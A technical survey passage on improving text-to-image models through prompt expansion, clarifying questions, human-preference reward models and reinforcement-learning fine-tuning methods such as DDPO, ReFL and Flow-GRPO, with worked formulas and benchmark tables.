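The best combination was long captions in training and expanded prompts at generation time. Expanding a prompt helps partly because it makes the prompt look more like a training caption, apart from any detail it adds. When Zeng and colleagues repeated each short prompt twelve times, which added no detail, the score of the model trained only on long captions rose from 0.17 to 0.49.

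Betker and colleagues had found a similar benefit with GPT-4 as the rewriter. On DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, expansion raised DALL-E 3's score from 70.4% to 81.0%, but Stable Diffusion XL's by only about four points. A vision-language model judged the images against the original prompts and was told to ignore any objects those prompts had not mentioned. The test could therefore reward a rewriter for clarifying the request but not penalise it for adding unwanted objects.

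The way developers train rewriters makes such additions likely. For Qwen-Image-2.0's Prompt Enhancer, the Qwen team started from detailed image descriptions and had a language model degrade them into short, casual prompts, removing details such as lighting, texture or layout. A second language model then learned to reverse the process. The team next applied reinforcement learning, in which a frozen generator drew images from the rewritten prompts and the rewriter earned rewards for visual consistency, attractiveness and adherence to rules about text. Because many detailed descriptions shrink to the same short prompt, a rewriter trained this way learns which details usually accompany "three red cups on a blue table" but cannot determine which ones a particular user has in mind.

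*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured the harm from prompt rewriting in a preregistered experiment with 1,893 people. Each participant saw a target image and had at least ten attempts to reproduce it, using DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting the prompts. Without rewriting, DALL-E 3's images were closer to the target than DALL-E 2's by 0.0164 in CLIP similarity. Silent rewriting removed 58% of that gain (95% confidence interval: 40% to 76%). The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning.

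The experiment also showed that about half of DALL-E 3's advantage came from people adapting their prompts to the better model, mainly by trial and error. A hidden rewriter makes this harder because it changes every prompt.

Reproducing a target image is a harsh test of a prompt rewriter, because every detail the rewriter invents is an error. Someone who wants any attractive picture of cups may welcome the added details, and today's rewriters are probably more careful than GPT-4 was in 2023. A simple safeguard is to show users the expanded prompt and let them edit it. This would also reveal changes made for the provider's purposes, such as those commentators suspected when Google's Gemini drew historically inaccurate people in 2024.

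### Reasoning before drawing

Some products now do more than rewrite prompts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode for an image generator whose design is undisclosed. In this mode, the system reasons about the request, can search the web, and can produce several images from one prompt. For a poster of this year's election results, it can look up figures that a rewriter without search would have to make up.

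There is little public evidence on how much the reasoning itself helps. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* tried one difficult prompt, a horse riding an astronaut. Both the ordinary and thinking modes handled it well, and the thinking mode's picture looked more like a photograph. A single prompt cannot show how often reasoning corrects a mistake.

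Thinking mode takes extra computation, and at launch OpenAI offered it only to paying users. It can make up to eight images at once. Developers paid $0.211 for one high-quality square image, so eight would cost about $1.69. Even after reasoning, the system can still misjudge what the user wants. OpenAI also trained it to turn requests that break OpenAI's rules into permitted ones.

### When to ask the user

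The alternative to guessing is a question. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of asking question a, given the conversation so far h, as

V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[ U(y) | h, a, o ] ] − max_y E[ U(y) | h ]

Here o is the user's answer, y is the result, and U(y) is the value of that result to the user. The first term is the expected value of the best choice after hearing the answer, and the second is the value of the best guess before hearing it.

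Suppose 60% of people who request a menu picture of cups on a table want empty space for prices, and a picture is worth 1 if it matches their preference and 0 otherwise. Always including the space yields 0.6 on average and asking first yields 1, so the question is worth 0.4. If 95% wanted the space, the question would be worth only 0.05, probably too little to justify the interruption. When generating images takes little compute, a system can instead draw one version with the space and one without, and learn the user's preference from which one they choose.

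*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested question-asking systems built on Google's Imagen 3. A language model played the user and answered questions about a target image. After 15 questions, the best system raised the VQAScore on COCO images from 0.298 to 0.775. The baseline generated images from a short, unexpanded prompt, so the comparison does not show that asking questions works better than a good prompt rewriter.

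The human ratings were less impressive than the scores. Raters compared three images from question-asking systems with one from the baseline, and chose a question-asking system's image as closest in content about 80% of the time or more. Random choice would have produced 75%. The advantage was clearer for style.

M R and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a language model to ask better questions. They removed details from long image descriptions and rewarded the model for recovering them from a simulated user. Without asking questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8% of the hidden details. Asking questions raised this to 27.7%, and training raised it further to 78.2%. The trained model recovered only 13.6% when it could not ask, so the improvement came from its questions rather than from better guessing.

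They then ran a preregistered study in which 76 people described target images and answered questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, people answered an average of 2.8 questions per image, compared with 4.9 with the untrained one, and finished sooner. Their images also improved more after the first prompt, with cosine similarity rising by 0.0160 compared with 0.0085. The first prompts already had a median length of 74 words, so even careful descriptions left out details that people could supply when asked.

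No group in the human study worked with a rewriter instead of a questioner, so the study did not compare asking questions with expanding the prompt. Participants could also look at the target throughout, whereas a café owner may not know what the picture should look like until one appears. Asking makes most sense when a user has something specific in mind and the likely answers lead to very different images. A few varied drafts may be more useful to someone who is still exploring.

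In simulation, the trained models also tended to stop asking questions too early when they could choose when to stop, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer hidden details than when they had to ask one question per detail. M R and colleagues also trained a version with simulated users who might lose patience, hoping it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. It did no better with impatient users than the version trained on patient ones.

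## Turning human judgements into a reward

Tuning an image generator takes far more scores than people could supply during training. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) scored 1,152 images in each of 150 rounds, or about 173,000 images for one model. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements beforehand and train a reward model, or scorer, to predict them.

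### Collecting the comparisons

Annotators usually compare two images instead of grading one, because most people can say which image they prefer, but one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5.

*HPSv3++* (2026) describes a recent scorer built from human judgements on a large scale. Its developers used a vision-language model to remove vague prompts, leaving about 185,000, and generated six images for each with Qwen-Image. Annotators compared the images in pairs, choosing the one that followed the prompt better or the one that looked better. Appearance included anatomy, texture and obvious signs of AI generation. Group leaders then inspected the labels, and technical staff made spot checks.

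The annotators produced about 309,000 labels. The developers checked them with two automated judges, a vision-language model and the older scorer HPSv3, and discarded every label that both judges contradicted, leaving about 212,000. This step probably removed many careless labels, but also some based on details that neither judge could detect. The test pairs come from the same filtered set, so the new scorer's measured accuracy is probably too high.

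All six candidates came from Qwen-Image because, in tuning, the scorer has to rank images from a single generator. Many older datasets pair images from different generators, and a scorer can do well on such pairs by recognising the better generator's style.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most scorers learn from comparisons through a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each image a score r and assumes that

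P( A preferred to B ) = σ( r(c, A) − r(c, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^{−z})

Suppose the prompt c is "three red cups on a blue table", image A scores 1.2 and image B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that A would win 69% of comparisons with B. Arena's ratings follow the same formula on a different scale, where this gap would be about 139 points, but they apply to whole generators rather than to single images, as a reward model's scores do.

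To fit the scorer, developers adjust its weights to lower the average of

L = −log σ( r(c, x_w) − r(c, x_l) )

where x_w is the image that the annotator chose and x_l is the other one. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.37. If the annotator chose B, it is 1.17, and the push on the gap between the scores is more than twice as strong.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every image for a prompt would change nothing. A score of 1.2 means that an image should usually beat one with a score of 0.4, not that it is good. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows winning images from a widely used dataset that have visible artefacts or unnatural colours. When both images in a pair are flawed, the label does not show what a good one would look like.

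Disagreement between people also limits how accurate a scorer can be. If 69% of people prefer A to B, the average loss is lowest when A scores 0.8 higher than B. Even a perfect scorer would correctly predict only 69% of individual choices for this pair. Accuracy below 100% therefore reflects this disagreement as well as the scorer's mistakes.

### The main datasets and scorers

ImageReward (2023) learned from 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators. PickScore (2023) learned from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of choices by users of a web app who wrote their own prompts. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of preference training for image editing, reports that PickScore was trained on more than 500,000 samples. HPSv2 used 798,090 choices on about 433,000 pairs of images. On average, each pair received fewer than two choices, too few to show much about how divided people are over any one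 pair.

These scorers were adapted from fairly small networks, ImageReward from BLIP, which can caption images, and the other two from CLIP. In 2025, HPSv3 instead used a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, and a new dataset, HPDv3, with about 1.17 million comparisons. The dataset includes images from older and newer generators as well as professional photographs. UnifiedReward, also from 2025, uses one vision-language model to assess both generated images and answers to questions about images.

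The table shows what percentage of human choices each scorer predicted on four test sets, where guessing would give 50%. Zhang and colleagues compiled all the rows except the last, which comes from *HPSv3++*. DRM is Zhang and colleagues' own scorer.

| Scorer | Built on | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPDv2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | CLIP | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
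| ImageReward | BLIP | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | CLIP | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 (7B) | Qwen2-VL | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| DRM | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 64.1 | 73.4 | 82.2 | 74.0 |
| HPSv3++ | Qwen3-VL | 66.0 | 70.5 | – | 86.7 |

Of the three scorers from 2023, PickScore and HPSv2 are each the most accurate on the test from their own dataset (Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2, respectively), but ImageReward is slightly behind HPSv2 on its own test. Accuracy on ImageReward's test has hardly risen since 2023, despite much larger networks and datasets. Perhaps its annotators disagreed so often that little room for improvement remains.

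HPSv3++ reaches 86.7% accuracy on HPDv3, but part of this may come from recognising strong generators. The last stage of its training adds a component that infers from an image how capable its generator was, and uses unlabelled groups of images from stronger and weaker generators. This stage raised accuracy on HPDv3 by 10.2 percentage points. On pairs where Qwen-Image made both images, it added 4.4 points for looks and 8.3 for prompt-following, so recognising generators can't explain the whole gain. In a separate test, twelve people compared images from two copies of Qwen-Image, one tuned with HPSv3 and one with HPSv3++, and preferred those from the HPSv3++ copy 77.5% of the time.

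Zhang and colleagues built DRM from a diffusion model because they think CLIP-style encoders capture what an image contains better than how it looks. They removed the last three layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's network and added a small part that outputs a score. After one pass through low-resolution training data, the network reached 71.9% accuracy on HPDv3 with its pretrained weights and 59.3% with random weights, so what it had learned from generating images helped. The larger HPSv3 is still more accurate than DRM on three of the four tests.

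DRM can also score unfinished images. Its accuracy on HPDv3 was 74.0% for clean images, 73.0% at noise step 500 and 65.1% at the much noisier step 750. Scoring images during generation could help show which step introduced an error, such as a fourth cup.

### What a single score hides

Suppose 60% of people prefer painterly pictures of cups and 40% prefer photographic ones. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss gives the painterly style a reward about 0.4 higher. The gap would be the same if every person had a slight preference for the painterly style and chose it 60% of the time. A generator that maximises this reward will produce painterly cups for everyone, including the 40% who prefer photographic ones.

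To separate these cases, a dataset needs many ratings per image and a record of who gave them. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) presents such a dataset, covering art and photography, and uses it to train a predictor of individual preferences. *DyCoRM* (2026) instead presents a scorer that takes the judging criterion as an input. Someone who needs a picture for a menu could then prioritize empty space over atmosphere.

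A single score also mixes taste with prompt-following. Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, point out that human choices combine image quality, match to the prompt and personal taste. If annotators often prefer a more beautiful image to one with the right number of cups, the scorer learns to give the count little weight. Ban and colleagues found that votes capture general appeal well but reveal little about rarer requirements, such as including every object in a long list. Separate labels for prompt-following and looks, like those for HPSv3++, reduce this problem.

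Preference labels usually leave out safety. Neither of the two HPSv3++ labels records whether an image is permitted. If a prompt asks for a gory injury, the picture that shows it most clearly should rank highest on prompt-following. Removing such prompts from the data does not solve the problem, because then nothing in training lowers the scores of prohibited images. Cheng Xian and colleagues note that one public preference dataset, open-image-preferences, contains only prompts that passed a toxicity filter. A scorer trained on it could be accurate on the test set and still give a prohibited image a high score.

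### How many comparisons are enough

Ban and colleagues, who work at Arena, trained a scorer on about five million votes from its users and saved copies of it during training. They then used each copy, together with rewards based on checklists, to tune FLUX.2-dev. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the tuned models' images with those of the original.

| Human votes behind the scorer | Win rate of the tuned model |
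|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | 61.1% |
| about 5.6 million | 64.2% |

An untuned model would score 50%, so the first 100,000 votes produced about three quarters of the total gain. Ban and colleagues ran each setting only once, and the small gain from 100,000 to 500,000 votes could be due to chance. Still, each further gain requires many more votes.

Choosing the comparisons well should therefore save labels. With six images per prompt, there are fifteen possible pairs, and some teach the scorer much more than others. For a simple scorer that adds up weighted features of the image, r = w · f, statistical theory gives the information from one comparison as

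I = p(1−p) · Δf Δfᵀ

where p is the probability that the first image wins and Δf is the difference between the two images' features. The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 for an even contest, 0.21 at 69% and only 0.05 at 95%. A useful pair therefore has an uncertain outcome but clearly different images. Two nearly identical pictures of cups meet only the first condition. In practice p comes from the current scorer, so anything it overlooks can also distort the choice of pairs.

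Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026), in *Seeing Through Preferences*, cite a study in which training on a carefully chosen 5% or so of a preference dataset worked better than training on all of it. Their own method adds comparisons to existing labels. It makes many distorted copies of the winning image in each of 7,459 human-labelled pairs, discards copies whose reward scores are too close to the original's, and keeps a varied selection of the rest as losing images. This requires no new annotation, but the method relies on scores from ImageReward and an automatic predictor of aesthetic quality to determine which distortions count as different. The training data could therefore omit faults that neither scorer detects, such as an extra cup.

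### AI judges

A vision-language model can also choose the better image instead of a person. This is cheap and fast, but the model's choice can depend on which image comes first. Ban and colleagues therefore presented each pair in both orders when they evaluated their models.

They also repeated the evaluation with GPT-5.4 and got different results. With Gemini as the judge, the scorer trained on millions of Arena votes led to a higher win rate over the original model than the much older PickScore (64.2% against 58.1%). With GPT-5.4 as the judge, PickScore did better, at 61.1% against 56.1%. Someone using only one of these judges could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the extra votes were worth collecting.

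Human voters on Arena later rated the final tuned FLUX.2-dev 69 points above the original, which implies it would win about 60% of direct comparisons. The two AI judges had given the final models win rates between 57% and 66%. They were right that tuning had helped, but less reliable about how much, or about which scorer was better. This suggests using AI judges to label clear cases when training a scorer, and checking a sample of their labels against human judgements.

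### Preferences without annotators

Cheng Xian and colleagues created comparisons by changing the text instead of the image. A language model edits an accurate caption so that it no longer matches the image, for example by turning "three trees" into "five trees". The original caption then counts as preferred for that image. They then train the generator to remove noise from the image better with the original caption than with the edited one, relative to a frozen copy of the generator.

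They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 against methods trained on human choices from Pick-a-Pic, including Diffusion-DPO, which trains the generator directly on preference pairs. The percentages show how often each tuned model's image scored higher than the original model's.

| Score used for the comparison | Human choices | Altered captions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 58.8% | 62.6% |
| ImageReward | 63.6% | 75.8% |
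| HPSv2 | 70.2% | 75.8% |
| PickScore | 71.6% | 70.6% |

Altered captions did better than human labels on three of the four scores. With a second training method, Diffusion-KTO, human labels did better on HPSv2, with 84.4% against 71.4%. The altered captions also relied partly on human labels, because they were paired with the images that people had preferred in Pick-a-Pic.

Caption edits that changed objects or their number mattered most for CLIP similarity. Edits to spatial relations were less useful, and leaving them out improved some results. Cheng Xian and colleagues suspect that words such as "left" are often ambiguous because the caption does not specify the viewpoint. If so, altered captions may not help generators much with spatial relations, one of their most persistent weaknesses.

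Chen and colleagues instead used professional photographs as the preferred images and had an older model redraw the most eye-catching part of each one, usually less well. Tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium on just 512 such pairs gave results comparable to those of existing preference methods on automated metrics. The method removes nearly all the annotation work, but it still relies on photographers and websites having selected good pictures. It probably teaches realism and fine detail better than counting, and photographs offer little guidance for producing cartoons. Some of the scoring models used in the evaluation were also trained on the kind of preference labels that Chen and colleagues criticise.

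### Scores from the generator's own errors

A generator can also supply a reward without any labels or outside scorer. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, add noise to an image that the generator has just made and measure how accurately the generator recovers that noise. The reward is

S = −log MSE(c)

where MSE(c) is the mean squared error with prompt c as input. A low error gives a high reward, which they call self-confidence. They expected a well-trained generator to be more accurate on realistic images that match the prompt.

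On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they reported that training on this reward raised GenEval from 0.65 to 0.71 and a text-rendering score from 0.61 to 0.67. Forty people compared the images and favoured the tuned model. But scores from human-preference models barely changed, and training on too many denoising steps produced blank or textureless images.

Those blank images point to the reward's weakness. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) showed in *CANDOR* that noise is easier to recover from simple images, whether or not they match the prompt. They generated groups of images for the same prompt and checked whether the correct images scored higher than the incorrect ones. Self-confidence ranked 48% of pairs correctly on GenEval and 51% on text rendering, no better than chance.

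Their alternative measures how much the prompt helps:

D = log MSE(∅) − log MSE(c)

where ∅ is an empty prompt. Suppose a plain blue image has an error of 0.200 with the cup prompt and 0.202 without it, while a detailed picture of three cups has errors of 0.400 and 0.420. Self-confidence favours the blue image, with a score of 1.61 against 0.92. CANDOR favours the cups, with 0.049 against 0.010, because the prompt makes more difference to the prediction. The subtraction cancels any difficulty that raises both errors by the same factor.

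CANDOR ranked 60% of pairs correctly on GenEval and 63% on text rendering. That is well above chance, but far from reliable for a single pair. Averaged over many images, it was enough to improve Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

| Model, as tested by Lee and colleagues | GenEval | Text rendering | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Tuned on self-confidence (Kim and Cho's released model) | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
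| Tuned on CANDOR | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.09 |

Kim and Cho's gains almost disappeared in this test. When Lee and colleagues trained on self-confidence with their own recipe, the GenEval score fell to 0.47 and the images became visibly simpler. Stronger classifier-free guidance did not match CANDOR's text-rendering score, so CANDOR does more than strengthen the prompt's influence.

CANDOR needs no preference labels, but it requires two network evaluations for every noise sample, one with the prompt and one without. Lee and colleagues tested it on only one base model, and they warn that CANDOR can strengthen harmful content when the prompt asks for it.

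### Rewards that give reasons

Some reward models replace the single opaque score with answers to specific questions. VisionReward, introduced in 2024, has a vision-language model answer a list of yes/no questions about an image and adds up the answers:

r(c, x) = Σ_k w_k · a_k(c, x)

Here a_k is 1 if the answer to question k is yes and 0 if no, and w_k is that question's weight. Developers fit the weights to human comparisons. If "Is the number of objects right?" has a weight of 0.8 and two images differ only on that answer, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will prefer the image with the right number 69% of the time.

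The fitted weights are a test of the reasons, because a question that does not help predict people's choices should get a weight near zero. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Ban et al., 2026) applies this idea to written rules by penalising the total size of the weights during fitting, which removes rules that contribute little.

Ban and colleagues' checklists contain 182,230 questions for 10,000 prompts, about 18 per prompt. The questions form a tree, so if the answer to "Are there cups?" is no, "Are the cups red?" automatically counts as no. A second list checks for things the user did not want, such as extra objects. It applies only when a language model classifies the prompt as strict, as with a request for a spaceship with no background. "Cat in red moccasins" is not strict because it leaves the image model free to add details.

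They tuned FLUX.2-dev on different combinations of these rewards, and Gemini compared the results with the original model:

| Reward used for tuning | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Checklist of requested content only | 36.6% |
| Human-preference scorer only | 50.7% |
| Both | 58.9% |
| Both, plus the check for unwanted content on strict prompts | 64.2% |

Training on the checklist alone produced worse images than the original model's, so a list of correct elements is a poor substitute for overall preference. When combined with the preference scorer, the checklist added information that the votes had missed. These results also depend on how the generator exploited each reward during training, so they test the questions only indirectly.

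Two of the researchers classified 400 prompts by hand as strict or not, and agreed with the language model on 89.5% of them. But nobody audited the checklist questions. If a question misrepresents the prompt, the reward will train the generator to produce the wrong picture, although a developer can find and correct the question.

Annotators can also give reasons by marking the image. For *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), annotators marked implausible regions in 18,000 images and the words in each prompt that the image had got wrong. The researchers trained a model to predict these marks and used its predictions to select regions for redrawing. Redrawing could also help test which features affect people's choices. Attractive pictures often have correct hands, so a question about hands might predict people's choices even if nobody looked at the hands. A stronger test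 than this correlation would be to repair only the hands and see whether people change their choice.

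## Training the generator on rewards and comparisons

A reward model usually scores only the finished image, but training has to change how the network handles the many denoising steps that produce it. Some methods repeat ordinary training with more weight on high-scoring images. Others treat each denoising step as a random decision and reinforce the decisions that led to high-scoring images. A third group backpropagates the reward through the sampler. Training can also skip the reward model and use comparisons directly.

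### Reward-weighted training

Lee, Liu and colleagues took the simplest route in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models Using Human Feedback* (2023). People judged whether images from Stable Diffusion matched prompts about counts, colours and backgrounds, and a reward model learned to predict their judgements. The generator then trained on its own images with the usual denoising loss, multiplied by a weight that depends on the reward:

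L = E[ w(c, x) · ‖ ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c) ‖² ]

Lee, Liu and colleagues went through the cycle of generating, scoring and training once. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, repeated it, using 10,000 images per round. In one version they weighted each image in proportion to exp(κ·r), where r is the image's score and κ sets how strongly the training favours high scores. Suppose four images for the cup prompt score 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. With κ = 5, the best image gets 67% of the total weight, the middle two 15% each and the worst 3%. Training therefore still imitates the worst image slightly instead of moving away from it.

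The method needs few changes to existing training code. In theory, maximising a likelihood weighted in this way approximately maximises the reward under a KL limit. But Black and colleagues point out that this justification does not apply to diffusion models, because the denoising loss is only loosely related to likelihood. In their experiments, shorter and more frequent rounds improved results up to a point and then made them worse. No setting matched the rewards they reached with policy gradients.

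### Denoising as a series of decisions

Their policy-gradient method is denoising diffusion policy optimization, or DDPO. It uses the fact that an ordinary diffusion sampler adds a little fresh noise at each step. The next latent x_{t−1} therefore comes from a Gaussian distribution around a mean μ_θ that the network determines, and its log-probability is easy to compute:

log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = −‖ x_{t−1} − μ_θ(x_t, t, c) ‖² / (2σ_t²) + constant

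DDPO generates images, scores them, and changes the weights in the direction

∇J = E[ Σ_t r(c, x_0) · ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

At each step, the sampler lands a small random distance from the mean. If the finished image scores well, the update moves the mean towards where the sampler landed, making that move more likely next time. Black and colleagues subtract the prompt's average reward from each image's reward and divide by the standard deviation, so below-average images get negative scores and the update moves the mean away from where the sampler landed. A single image is a poor guide because most of its random moves had nothing to do with its score. Over many images, the effects of these irrelevant moves tend to cancel out.

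The reward enters this formula only as a number, so it can be anything a program can compute. Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce images with small or large file sizes, which nobody could request in a prompt because captions rarely mention file size. They also used a predictor of aesthetic quality as a reward. On the prompt "wolf", training on 20,000 scored images raised the average aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.63. A method that steers each image during generation, without training, reached 6.14 and took almost two minutes per image instead of four seconds.

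Another of their rewards measured how well an image matched its prompt. A vision-language model described each image, and a second program compared the description with the prompt. Training used 45 animals and three activities. The original model never succeeded at some combinations, such as a dolphin riding a bike. Training on such a prompt alone gives no useful signal, because every attempt fails. Training on many prompts together solved this, because what the model learned from easier animals carried over. The improvement also extended to new animals and new activities, such as taking an exam. However, nearly all the images became more like cartoons, although that style was not an explicit part of the reward.

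DDPO's main drawback is the number of images it needs. Each update used 256 new images, each made in 50 denoising steps, and a run of 50,000 images took about four hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. A second version of DDPO makes four updates from each batch. To correct for the model changing between updates, it multiplies each step's term by the ratio of the step's current probability to its probability when the image was made.

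Memory can also limit DDPO, even though its gradient is a sum with one term per denoising step and a program can compute these terms one at a time. The DDPO baseline in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covered only two denoising steps because of memory limits, so beating it is weak evidence against full DDPO.

Fan, Watkins and colleagues developed DPOK at about the same time as DDPO. Both use policy gradients, but DPOK adds a KL penalty and mostly trains a separate model for each prompt. Black and colleagues compared the two on four prompts, including "four wolves in the park", with ImageReward as the reward. A single DDPO model trained on all four prompts, without a KL penalty, scored higher than DPOK on each. Black and colleagues took DPOK's scores from its paper and used different training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

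### Following the reward's gradient through the sampler

Policy gradients find improvements by trial and error. When the reward model is a neural network, a program can instead calculate which changes to the pixels would raise the score, and then which changes to the generator's weights would produce those pixels. If f_θ is one denoising step, so that x_{t−1} = f_θ(x_t), the chain rule gives

dr/dθ = Σ_t (∂r/∂x_0) · (∂x_0/∂x_{t−1}) · (∂f_θ(x_t)/∂θ)

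The first factor measures how the score depends on the final image, the second how the final image depends on an earlier latent, and the third how that latent depends on the weights. To compute these factors, the program has to store the network's intermediate results from every step, so fifty steps need roughly fifty times as much memory for these results as one step.

ReFL, which Xu, Liu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward in 2023, avoids this by using the gradient of a single step. It runs most of the denoising without storing anything, stops at a random late step, and jumps directly to an estimate of the clean image:

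x̂_0 = ( x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t, c) ) / √ᾱ_t

The reward model scores this estimate, and the gradient passes back through one call to the network. ReFL stops late because estimates from very noisy latents are too blurred to score reliably. It also keeps some ordinary denoising training on captioned images, which limits how far the generator drifts.

DRaFT, by Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), runs every sampling step to produce the image but can limit the gradient to the last K steps. With K = 1, the sampler still makes 50 calls to the network, but the program stores intermediate results for only one. AlignProp, by Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), randomly varies how many steps the gradient covers, so earlier steps sometimes contribute. Both methods can also save memory by recomputing intermediate results when needed, which takes more time, and by training small add-on matrices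 (LoRA) instead of the whole network. Both raised rewards in far fewer training steps than DDPO.

A gradient truncated to the last denoising step carries little information about layout, which the early steps mostly decide. With a prompt for three cups, training on this gradient can sharpen a cup's rim but does little to prevent a fourth cup. Every step uses the same weights, so training on the last step also changes the early ones, but only indirectly. A gradient through more steps covers the layout, but it uses more memory and is less stable because it multiplies many derivatives together.

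These methods also need a reward with a usable gradient, which PickScore and ImageReward have. GenEval's checker counts boxes, and a small change to a pixel usually leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Policy gradients remain the natural choice for such rewards.

### Flow-GRPO

DDPO does not work directly on flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5. Their usual sampler is deterministic, so the initial noise determines every later latent, and there are no random steps to reinforce. The probability of a step is also hard to compute. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) traces much of the research on training such models by reinforcement learning to this difficulty.

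Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved both problems by adding noise to the sampler. For a step of size h, the new rule is

x_{t−h} = x_t − h · [ v_θ + (σ_t²/2t) · n̂ ] + σ_t √h · z

where v_θ is the predicted velocity, n̂ = x_t + (1−t)·v_θ is the network's estimate of the noise in the latent, z is fresh Gaussian noise and σ_t sets its strength. Without the terms in σ_t, this is the ordinary sampler. Fresh noise alone would leave the latent noisier than the network expects at that point, so the term with n̂ removes a little more of the predicted noise to compensate. With very small steps and accurate predictions, the latents at each noise level have the same distribution as before. The next latent now has a Gaussian distribution, as in DDPO, and its probability is easy to compute.

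Too little noise makes the images for a prompt so similar that training slows down, and too much ruins the images, so every reward is zero and training fails.

The second part of the method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers first used to train language models. For each prompt, the model generates a group of G images, and each image gets an advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

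A_i = ( r_i − mean ) / standard deviation

The four images from before have rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.5. The squared deviations are 0.09, 0, 0 and 0.09, which average 0.045, so the standard deviation is about 0.212. The advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the steps behind the best image more likely and those behind the worst image less likely, while the middle two images contribute nothing to the update. Older methods such as PPO usually train a second network to predict the average reward. GRPO uses the group mean instead.

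Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give the same advantages as rewards of 0.40, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.60, so a difference that may be only noise in the reward model can have as much influence as a real one. If all four rewards are equal, the group gives no training signal.

Flow-GRPO then maximises the average, over images i and steps t, of

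min( ρ · A_i, clip(ρ, 1−δ, 1+δ) · A_i ) − β · KL_t

Here ρ is the probability of the step under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the image, so it starts at 1. Suppose δ = 0.1. For the best image, the first term grows until ρ reaches 1.1 and then stays at about 1.56, so making the step even more likely doesn't increase it. For the worst image, the incentive to make the step less likely ends when ρ falls to 0.9. If an update has accidentally made a bad step more likely, the minimum keeps the gradient, so training can correct the mistake. Clipping therefore limits how much the model changes in response to any one batch. Black and colleagues use the same safeguard in DDPO but needed a δ of just 0.0001, probably because a latent has thousands of coordinates and tiny changes in each add up to a large change in the probability of the whole step.

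Clipping does not stop the model from drifting a long way over many batches. That is the job of the KL term, which compares each step with the original model. Both models use Gaussians with the same spread, so the penalty has a simple form:

KL_t = (h/2) · ( 1/σ_t + σ_t(1−t)/(2t) )² · ‖ v_θ − v_ref ‖²

In other words, the tuned model pays for every difference between its predicted velocity and the original's.

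Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 24 GPUs, with 24 images per prompt. They generated the training images in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times as fast. The 10-step images had blurred details and shifted colours, but training on them did not harm the final model, because GRPO relies only on how the images in a group compare with each other. At test time they went back to 40 steps.

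For counting prompts, the reward was 1 − |N − N*|/N*, where N* is the requested number of objects and N is the number the detector finds. This gives partial credit for near misses. If the prompt asks for three cups, an image with four earns 0.67 and an image with six earns 0.

The rise from 63% to 95% on GenEval came with large differences between skills:

| Test, by GenEval's checker | Before | After Flow-GRPO |
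|---|---|---|
| Counting two to four objects | 50% | 95% |
| Relative position | 24% | 99% |
| Two objects with different colours | 52% | 86% |
| All skills, with kinds of object absent from training | 64% | 90% |
| Counting five or six objects, after training on two to four | 13% | 48% |

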